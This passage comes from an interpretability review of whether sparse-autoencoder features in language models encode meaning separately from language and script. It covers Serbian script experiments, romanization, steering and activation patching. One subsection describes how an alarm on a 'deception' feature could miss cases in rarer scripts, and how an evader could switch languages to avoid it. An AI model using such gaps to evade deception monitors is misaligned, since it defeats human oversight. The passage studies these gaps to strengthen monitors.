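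Form may also matter unusually little at the last token. When the model reaches the full stop, it has read the whole sentence and is no longer processing any particular spelling. In the first study, unrelated Serbian sentences had an overlap of about 0.21 in the 27B model whether or not they shared a script. Features for Latin or Cyrillic script should have made same-script pairs overlap more, so such features must make up very little of what is active at the full stop. They might make up much more on the word "knjiga" itself.

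Karne also tried combining all the tokens in a sentence. Averaging them raised the overlap between the English and Russian texts from 0.34 to 0.46. Taking the maximum over tokens gave more than 0.94 for every comparison, so it is useless for telling them apart. Neither result is conclusive, because combining tokens hides which features are active on which words. A better test would compare matching words in the middle of the sentence, such as "knjiga" and "књига", and include unrelated sentences with the same token in the same position.

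### Features that miss the same meaning in Serbian

The second study also looks at individual features and their labels, and these results give less support to the idea of abstract features. Karne chose features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and took their labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features. A language model then discarded features whose labels didn't describe content. The remaining features should respond to a meaning in any language, so Karne tested whether they also fired on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which they didn't.

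| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to fire on the Serbian sentences 30.1% of the time on average, about four times the rate for the English paraphrases. The rate was 1.35 times as high for Serbian Cyrillic as for Serbian Latin, although the two versions differ only in their letters. One feature labeled "airport" fired on a sentence about the airport in Timbuktu in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

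These misses are consistent with the overlaps, because an overlap of 0.50 between Serbian and Russian already means that about a third of the features active on one text are inactive on the other. The misses also show that features with content labels are affected, including some that had just been active in two languages.

Karne regards the selection as strict because it keeps only features that already fired in both English and Russian. But it also makes the gap between English and Serbian look larger than it is. Some features fire only just above their threshold on a given sentence. The selection keeps the borderline features that happened to pass in English and Russian, but doesn't require them to pass in Serbian. If Karne had selected features that fired in English and Serbian instead, there would probably have been more misses in Russian and fewer in Serbian.

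The selection doesn't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts, since it used neither. If anything, selecting on Russian should have favored Cyrillic. The gap also appeared in every group of topics, with labels from a second language model, and without filtering by label. It was small or absent at layer 16 and clear by layer 53.

The labels also complicate the count of misses. Karne checked 60 of the misses by hand. The label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" missed a Serbian sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In such cases the feature did behave differently in Serbian, but it is unclear why it fired in English and Russian at all. If 58% is typical, the features missed a concept that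 was present in about 17% of the Serbian cases at layer 53, rather than 30%. The English figure would presumably fall too, but Karne checked only Serbian misses.

The increase with depth may also be partly an artifact. At layer 16, these features fired on roughly a fifth of unrelated sentences, compared with about 4% at layer 53. A feature that fires that often will fire on some Serbian sentences by chance. Even so, the lower reliability in Serbian at layer 53 is notable, because the features there are more selective and more reliable on English paraphrases.

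Smaller models did worse on Serbian. At the deepest layer tested, the features of Gemma 3 1B missed 53.8% of the Serbian cases and 5.9% of the English paraphrases, while those of the 12B model missed 32.6% and 10.0%.

Karne's explanation is that the features work best on the forms that are most common in training. The order fits this explanation, since English is far more common than Russian, Russian is more common than Serbian, and Serbian websites use Latin more often than Cyrillic. Serbian Cyrillic also takes about 15% more tokens than the same text in Latin, although differences in token count explained only 3% of the variation in overlap. Another difference is that Serbian Latin shares its alphabet with English, which may make names and international words easier to recognize.

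We also can't tell from a miss what happened inside the model. The model might represent the concept less strongly in Serbian Cyrillic, so that the feature's value falls just below its threshold. It might represent the concept in a somewhat different direction, which would be content-form entanglement. Or another feature might have fired instead, perhaps a more general one. A narrow Serbian feature is less likely, because a dictionary with 16,384 entries has little room for one. The encoder's value before the threshold would help to separate these cases, since a weakened concept should still give a much higher value than an unrelated sentence.

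### Using a labelled feature as a monitor

Suppose a company tries to detect deception by its model with an alarm on a feature labeled "deception". The label doesn't show which languages the feature works in. If the company tests the alarm only in English, it could find that the alarm catches more than 90% of cases, then deploy it to users who write in Serbian Cyrillic, where it might miss a third. Karne didn't test a deception feature, so the true figures could be better or worse.

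A sensitivity test like that of Tian and colleagues wouldn't reveal the problem if all its passages were in English. The test has to include the same content in every language and script the alarm is meant to cover.

A real monitor would probably do better than the results in the table, because it could read every token, not just the last. A concept missing at the full stop may be active a few words earlier. The monitor could also combine features. If three features each missed 35% of cases and their failures were independent, all three would miss the same case only 4% of the time. Their failures probably aren't independent, because all three would be weak in Serbian Cyrillic for the same reason.

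If someone is trying to evade the monitor, its highest miss rate across languages and scripts matters more than its average miss rate, because that person can try several and keep one that doesn't set off the alarm.

Karne suggests writing labels from examples in several languages, or flagging features that behave inconsistently across translations. These steps would warn people about a gap but wouldn't close it. Lowering the alarm's threshold for rarer languages might close it, but would cause more false alarms. The text could also be translated into English before it is checked, but this is a poor substitute if the monitor is supposed to detect what the model was computing when it read or wrote the original.

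### Why romanized text seems to give the opposite result

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest apparent evidence against shared features. It compares text in Hindi, Russian, Japanese and other languages with the same text romanized, or converted into Latin letters. The native and romanized versions activated largely separate sets of "language-associated" features, with an overlap of about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. Romanized text had almost no overlap with English either. Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the active features less, leaving an overlap of about 0.60.

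The explanation for most of the conflict is in how they chose the features. For each feature, they calculated how often it fires in each language, scaled these rates to add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the scaled rate for language $k$. A feature that fires only in Hindi has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally often in ten languages has an entropy of about 2.3. Verma and colleagues kept features that had low entropy and fired in at least 98% of the examples in some language and on at least 10% of the tokens.

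Almost no feature for a specific subject, such as overdue books, could pass that test, because hardly any sentences are about that subject. The method selects features that are active nearly all the time in one language, such as the Arabic-script feature described earlier, and these are the most likely to change when the script does.

Both results could come from the same model. Suppose, for example, that a sentence activates 50 features, of which 47 respond to content, grammar or punctuation and 3 respond to the script. Changing the script replaces those 3 with 3 others. The overlap is then 47/53, or 0.89, across all the features, but 0 across the script features alone. Karne's method measures the first number, and Verma and colleagues' method comes closer to measuring the second.

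So the romanization study gives little evidence about whether models store content separately from form. Verma and colleagues' method does not support their conclusion that models process different scripts "through disjoint subspaces". They do show that a feature that seems to mark Hindi usually marks Hindi written in its own script. Features that mark a language in any script seem to be uncommon, though Karne's first study gives weak evidence that some exist. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts overlapped by 0.28, compared with 0.19 for unrelated sentences in Serbian and English.

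The selection method also exaggerates the separation among form features. Verma and colleagues chose features separately for native and romanized text and then compared the two lists. A feature that fires in 99% of native Hindi examples and 97% of romanized ones could appear on the first list but not the second. Shuffling keeps every word in a text but still reduces the overlap to 0.60, which suggests how unstable the lists are.

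How rare the written form is probably matters as well. Serbian speakers use Latin script every day, whereas Verma and colleagues romanized their text with a standard conversion program, whose spellings can differ from those people use online. To check that the models understood the romanized text, they had the models translate it into English and scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference translation.

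| Language | Llama 3.2 1B, native | Llama 3.2 1B, romanized | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

Verma and colleagues argue that rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the 8B model translates romanized Russian nearly as well as Cyrillic and the features remain mostly separate. Their argument is reasonable for Russian, but both models do very badly on romanized Japanese, and we wouldn't expect a model to activate the same features for a text it can't translate as for a version it can. Across the nine languages that don't normally use Latin script, the average score for romanized text roughly doubles, from 0.16 in the smaller model to 0.33 in the larger one, and so does the overlap. Two models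 are too few to establish a link, but we would expect this pattern if unfamiliar spelling were part of the reason the features differ.

Differences between the models are a less convincing explanation. Verma and colleagues worked mostly with small models, and both groups found more overlap in larger ones. But Karne found 0.48 in Llama 3.1 8B, while Verma and colleagues found 0.25 in the closely related Llama 3 8B. The SAEs differ more than the models do. Verma and colleagues used SAEs for the output of each layer's neurons, which is only what that layer adds. Karne used SAEs for the running total that passes from layer to layer, which would still contain what earlier layers added.

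Depth may account for some of what remains. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over whole sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each in native and romanized form. A probe could barely distinguish the scripts in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B but could do so almost perfectly in the later ones. The early result is surprising because the two scripts use different tokens. The near-perfect separation in later layers fits the sharp fall in overlap that Karne found near the output, where the model has to produce a particular script. Gurgurov and colleagues could also switch the script of the model's output by steering along a single direction, mostly without changing the meaning.

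Their other main finding is a reason for caution about the Serbian results. They decoded the intermediate layers of several models as if each were the last, to see which token the model would have produced at that point. When Llama 2 13B converted "kaduva", the Malayalam word for "tiger", into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, pieces of the word appeared in Latin letters before the Devanagari ones did. If a model does something similar when it reads Cyrillic, the features shared by "knjiga" and "књига" might represent the word's Latin spelling or its sound rather than the idea of a book. The English-Russian comparison mostly avoids this problem because, apart from names and some international words, an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase don't sound alike.

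The most direct way to resolve the conflict would be to apply both methods to the same texts. Researchers could measure the overlap of all active features between native-script Hindi and romanized Hindi as people actually spell it, and select language-associated features for the two Serbian scripts. If the choice of features explains most of the disagreement, the Hindi overlap should be fairly high in a model that handles romanized Hindi well, and the two Serbian scripts should have largely separate language features.

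## What changing form features and content features separately shows

Karne's overlap figures show which features are active, but not how the model uses them. A French sentence about an overdue book might activate one feature for the book and another for French, while a later layer might respond only to the two together. Conversely, an SAE might have a single "overdue book in French" feature even though the model uses the two parts of its direction separately, much as Gemma 2 2B read the letter S from the "short" feature.

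To find out whether a model handles content and form separately, researchers have to change one and see whether the other stays the same. Suppose a French prompt asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), and the model answers "grand". If the model handles them separately, replacing its French features with Chinese ones should produce the Chinese word for "large", and replacing its features for "small" with features for "hot" should produce "froid", the French word for "cold". If it handles them together, changing the language might also destroy the meaning, or a change of meaning that works in English might fail in French.

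### Removing and adding a language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for language features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the models the same sentences in ten languages and used the contrastive method, scoring each feature by how much stronger it was on average in one language than in the other nine. They then removed the directions of the two top-scoring features from the model's activations. If $\hat d$ is a feature's direction scaled to length 1, the new activation vector is

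$$x' = x - (\hat d \cdot x)\,\hat d$$

This is more thorough than setting the feature to zero, because it also removes whatever other features contribute along the same direction.

Removing a language's features raised the model's prediction loss much more on text in that language than on text in other languages. In some layers, removing both French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one separately, so the model may partly compensate for a missing feature with the other. The labels are only approximate, since in six layers of Gemma 2 2B the second "French" feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing it raised the loss on Spanish text too.

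Language features also respond to the language of the surrounding text. When Deng and colleagues put a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature activated more strongly on the noun than when the noun stood alone, and the feature for the noun's own language activated more weakly.

A model that has lost its French features may still represent what a sentence is about and lack only the information that the next word should be French. Its loss on French text would rise in either case, so these results don't show whether content survives.

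Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, applied a stricter rule, SAE-LAPE, to Llama 3.2 1B and 15 languages. As in Verma and colleagues' study, a feature had to fire in nearly every example in one language. It also had to fire less than half as often in every other language. Of about two million features across all layers, 540 passed, mostly in the middle and late layers.

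In a further experiment, all of a language's features were changed at once, at every token and in every layer. Subtracting a fifth of each feature's highest value made the model worse at predicting that language and had relatively little effect on most others. Adding the same amount hardly affected predictions in that language but could disrupt them in others. English was an exception, perhaps because its features are more specialized and fewer of them fire often enough to satisfy the rule.

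In another experiment, the model wrote without a prompt. Adding a language's features made it write in that language more often, although stronger steering produced more incoherent text. When the model wrote code, it kept the syntax in English and switched only comments and quoted text. In one example, a line of Python that checks for the word "bathroom" is followed by a command to print a German sentence about bathroom hygiene. Language features evidently don't control everything about form, since the model could change language and still write code. But without a prompt, there was no fixed content to preserve.

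Some of the selected features also seem to carry content. The strongest examples for two Korean features are about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and one Thai feature responds to the word "Thailand". The Korean features fire in nearly every Korean example, so they can't respond only to King Sejong. But steering with them might introduce some Korean history along with the Korean language. That would look like content-form entanglement in the model, even if the mixing came from the SAE.

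### How much meaning survives a change of language

In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured meaning, using Gemma 2 2B and 9B and SAEs with 16,384 features per layer. For each of four languages, they compared how strongly features activated on 1,000 English sentences and on their translations, and picked the three features with the largest difference. They then gave the model 500 open-ended English prompts and increased one feature in one layer by that difference, which keeps the change close to what happens in real text.

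The table shows the results for the 9B model, using the best of the three features. For comparison, the researchers asked an instruction-tuned version of the model to answer in the target language. They measured how similar the output was in meaning to the prompt with LaBSE, a model that assigns similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, even across languages.

| Language | Steered: right language | Steered: similarity | Instructed: right language | Instructed: similarity |
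|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 98% | 0.51 | 36% | 0.28 |
| Japanese | 94% | 0.44 | 60% | 0.44 |
| Spanish | 89% | 0.46 | 79% | 0.60 |
| French | 85% | 0.40 | 63% | 0.48 |

Steering a single feature is enough to change the output's language. Chou and colleagues also conclude that steering can preserve meaning, because the steered scores are about the same as the similarity between two unsteered English outputs for the same prompt (0.456). But the steered scores measure the similarity between an output and its prompt, so the match is weak evidence that steering preserves meaning.

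Any output in the wrong language also counts as 0 in these scores. Dividing each score by the share of outputs in the right language gives the average similarity when the switch worked. This is 0.46 to 0.52 for steering and 0.74 to 0.78 for instructions, assuming the researchers scored both the same way. Some of the gap may come from the instruction-tuned model restating the prompt in its answer, but the gap still suggests that steering loses some of the meaning.

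The examples give the same impression. Without steering, the model wrote that artificial intelligence is important because it can help us solve problems. When steered toward Chinese, it wrote that AI helps us work faster, and when steered toward Spanish, that artificial intelligence is important because it is the intelligence that human beings have. Both steered outputs stayed on topic, but the Spanish sentence makes little sense. Questions with one right answer would be a better test, since open-ended prompts allow many good continuations.

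### Grammatical features that work in many languages

The reverse test changes content and keeps the language. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on number, tense and gender, comparing Llama 3 8B, which was trained mostly on English, with Aya 23 8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

Researchers trained a probe for each grammatical concept and language on activations from each model's middle layer, then kept the 32 SAE features that they estimated affected the probe most. For the same concept in different languages, these sets overlapped by up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, so a model doesn't seem to need a balanced mixture of languages to develop shared features.

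Ablating all the features shared by at least two languages reduced the Llama probes' performance to 61% on average, which is near chance. Ablating just the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs mostly on English text, which could make features look more shared across languages than they are. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent rarer language-specific features weakly or lose them. The model might have a separate Turkish plural feature that the SAE lacks. The ablation partly addresses this concern, because the probes were trained on the model's full activations and could have used Turkish information missing from the SAE, yet they did badly without the shared features. This argument works only if the researchers kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place during the ablation,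 as they did in their next experiment.

In that experiment, the researchers changed a single feature while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish, to try to make it write, for example, a past-tense verb instead of a present-tense one. This often worked, though not for every concept, and it rarely affected other grammatical properties. They didn't measure whether the rest of the meaning stayed the same.

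Number and tense are partly content, because they indicate how many people did something and when. Grammatical gender is often closer to form. The word for "table" is feminine in French and masculine in German, although both words mean the same thing. These results therefore show that models share grammatical features across languages, which is slightly different from showing that they represent a sentence's meaning in a shared way.

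### The opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese

The clearest test of both content and language comes from experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, summarized in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used features from a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. *Circuit Tracing* describes this transcoder as a more interpretable substitute for some of the model's layers. Like an SAE, it represents activity as a few active features, but it learns to reproduce what those layers compute, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another.

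In all three languages, features for "small" and for opposites led to features for "large", while other features represented the language. The researchers then replaced each part in turn.

| Features removed | Features inserted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Synonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Small | Hot | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| The prompt's language | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

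The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. If they had been tied to English, inserting them into a French prompt should have produced an English answer or nonsense. Instead, the model used the inserted content correctly and expressed it in the right language. This is much stronger evidence that the features are not tied to one language than finding that they fire in several.

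The circuits weren't identical, however. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential in all three. English also had an advantage because the shared features for "large" tended to promote the English word directly, while the circuits for other languages relied more on features for a word in a specific language, such as "large" in Chinese. Claude therefore has shared features earlier on and features that combine content with form near the output, where it produces a word.

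The researchers also measured how many features fire on both a paragraph and its translation, and compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers. The proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

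In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They found similar shared features even in models trained without English, so the sharing doesn't depend on English as a common language. They could also suppress one language and substitute another by changing a small set of features in late layers.

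The experiment with opposites used very simple content, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts. For example, the "opposite" features partly work by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to, and the transcoder doesn't represent this.

### When language and content reach the last token

If a model handles language and content separately, the two might take effect in different layers. Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested for this in three models in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They chose sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as from Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as from Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the last token's activation vector from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time.

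The copied vector could carry the sentence's content, the output language or both. To find out which, the researchers also tried a vector from a different sentence and the average of vectors from many sentences. If these work as well as the vector from the right sentence, the improvement can't come from that sentence's content.

In layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B, copying a vector from a run with English as its target language switched most outputs to English, whichever sentence the vector came from. The researchers scored outputs with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words and letter sequences a translation shares with a reference. Vectors from the same sentence and from a different one both raised the score against the English reference by 28.5 points. Some of the original content presumably survived, since using a different sentence didn't reduce the gain. The score doesn't show how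 much survived, because any two English sentences share some words and letter sequences.

Content had an effect one layer later. When both runs had the same target language, a vector from the right sentence beat one from the wrong sentence by 0.4 points in layer 16 and 4.4 points in layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions, vectors from the right question gave 22% accuracy in layer 16 and 71% in layer 17, while accuracy with vectors from the wrong question stayed near chance. The reading result is weaker evidence, because the copied vector may have supplied only the letter of the right answer.

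| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The order is the same in all three models, although the change is more gradual in Llama. Qian and Scherrer describe the first stage as a default to English, which fits English's advantage in Claude. The choice between closely related languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, comes much later.

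These layers show when information at the last token can change the output. But the model may have represented the content earlier, on the words of the sentence itself, and moved it to the last token in layer 17.

Qian and Scherrer also tested whether the copied vectors could still switch the output language without sentence-specific content. They divided the SAE features in each vector into those active for at least 90% of sentences and those active for fewer, and removed the second group. In layer 16, the output still switched to English at least as often, and its score improved by 4.6 points. From layer 17 on, the same removal lowered the score, by 3.6 points in layer 17 and 18.5 in layer 28. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen features was even worse. So, at least in layer 16, most of the sentence-specific information in the vector can be removed without affecting the output language.

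### What the SAEs leave out

Copying a whole vector switched the output to English, but changing SAE features did not. In the layers where the switch began, copying whole vectors resulted in English for 76% to 97% of Gemma's outputs. Removing the features for the original language, adding those for English, or doing both left the figure at 0% to 5%, the same as with no intervention. Making the change four times as strong didn't raise it.

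One reason is that a few features can't represent the switch well. Qian and Scherrer took the difference between the average vectors for the two translation directions and calculated how much of its squared length the 50 most relevant features could reproduce. The features reproduced 80% in layer 13 but only 48% in layer 15 and 54% in layer 16. (Fifty random directions would reproduce about 2%.) Using 100 features in layer 15 raised its share only to 54%.

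The SAEs also leave out part of every activation. The researchers measured this as

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

where $\hat x$ is the SAE's reconstruction. Fidelity was 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma, so the missing part was 4% to 10% as long as the whole vector. It was only 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama, where the researchers considered it too low to run the feature test at all. Even Gemma's small error could matter. The difference between two languages may be short compared with the whole vector, so a large part of it could fit inside the error.

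Counting features can understate entanglement, because the features could look perfectly separate if the SAE has left the entangled part in its reconstruction error.

Differences between the experiments may explain why Gemma's language didn't switch, even though Chou and colleagues succeeded with a single feature. Chou and colleagues tested different models and layers, and they switched outputs away from English rather than toward it. Qian and Scherrer also changed features only at the last token of the prompt. Andrylie and colleagues changed them at every token in every layer, which would matter if the model also uses earlier words to determine the language.

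The result was reversed for closely related languages. Fifty features could reproduce 91% to 95% of the difference between them, but changing these features had no clear effect. Even copying the whole vector switched only 6% to 7% of outputs, so the features had little effect to reproduce. An SAE can therefore represent a distinction well at a token where changing it barely affects the output.

### Forced successes and misleading failures

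Many of the successful interventions set features to unnaturally high strengths. In the experiment with opposites, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their strength on a real synonym prompt, and the swap began to work at about four times that strength. Brinkmann and colleagues also had to set features outside their observed range and tune the strength for each concept and language. These results show that a direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it that much.

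Strong steering can also make separate representations look entangled. If a model loses the meaning of a sentence when we add the French feature at six times its usual strength, the cause may be general damage to the activations rather than entanglement. Adding an equally large random vector would help to distinguish these explanations. If the random vector destroys the meaning just as often, the loss isn't specific to French.

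The need to tune the strength separately for each language is harder to interpret. If a plural feature needs more strength in Turkish than in German, it might be partly tied to German, or Turkish activation vectors might be longer, so that the same change has less effect. In Claude, the synonym swap began to work at about the same strength in all three languages, which is some evidence that the features it used were not tied to a particular language.

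An intervention can also fail because of the SAE. If ablating a "small" feature doesn't change the French answer, the model may have a separate French representation of "small", or a narrower feature may have absorbed the broad feature's direction in French text. Removing the whole direction, as Deng and colleagues did, deals with absorption, but if the SAE has split the concept into several features with different directions, researchers would have to remove them as a group.

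Even a feature with a real effect on a probe may not affect what the model writes. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a strong effect on their probes had little effect on the model's translations.

### What real entanglement would look like

Some interaction between content and language is unavoidable, since the model has to choose words that fit both. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a study of models that switch language by mistake, describes two interacting processes, one that maintains the target language and one that represents meaning. A feature near the output that represents "large" in Chinese is therefore weak evidence of entanglement. It would be more significant if the model couldn't combine content and language correctly in the middle layers, where it seems to do most of its work on content.

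A model that knows something in one language but not in another does not necessarily store it in a language-specific form. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues describe models that answer a question requiring several facts correctly when it is asked in English but fail when it is asked in another language. The model may have stored the facts in a form it can access only from English text, or the facts may be shared and the model may have failed to retrieve them. Inserting the content features from the English run into the run in the other language would help separate these possibilities. If the model then answered correctly, it could evidently use the same content in that language.

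A more direct test doesn't need an SAE at all. Let $h$ be the model's average activation vector over many sentences with a given content and form. If the two are separate, we can predict the vector for one combination from three others:

$$h(\text{book, French}) \approx h(\text{book, English}) + h(\text{bridge, French}) - h(\text{bridge, English})$$

Researchers could insert either this predicted vector or the real average for French text about books into the model and compare the results. If the model writes equally well in French about books with both, any difference between the vectors doesn't matter for that task. Entanglement would make the predicted vector consistently fail where the real one works, for example by producing good French about the wrong subject. Adding the difference between the two vectors should then repair the answer, and the same difference should work on new French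 sentences about books but not on those about other subjects. Absorption and splitting couldn't explain such a result, because the test uses no features. The test also avoids unnatural steering strengths.

The same design would work for other kinds of form, which researchers have tested much less than language. The steering experiments with the code-error feature and with drawings of faces changed content across formats but didn't swap the formats. Researchers could also test register by swapping the features that Andrylie and colleagues found for conversational English and formal writing, then checking whether the claim in a sentence stays the same.

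Base64 would be a harder case, because a model has to decode the text before it can represent its content. A failure in early layers might only mean that the model hadn't finished decoding. Researchers would need a model that reliably answers questions written in base64, and would have to look in the layers after it has decoded the text. If content features from ordinary English still failed there while features from other base64 prompts worked, that would be good evidence that the model's representation of the content depends on the encoding.
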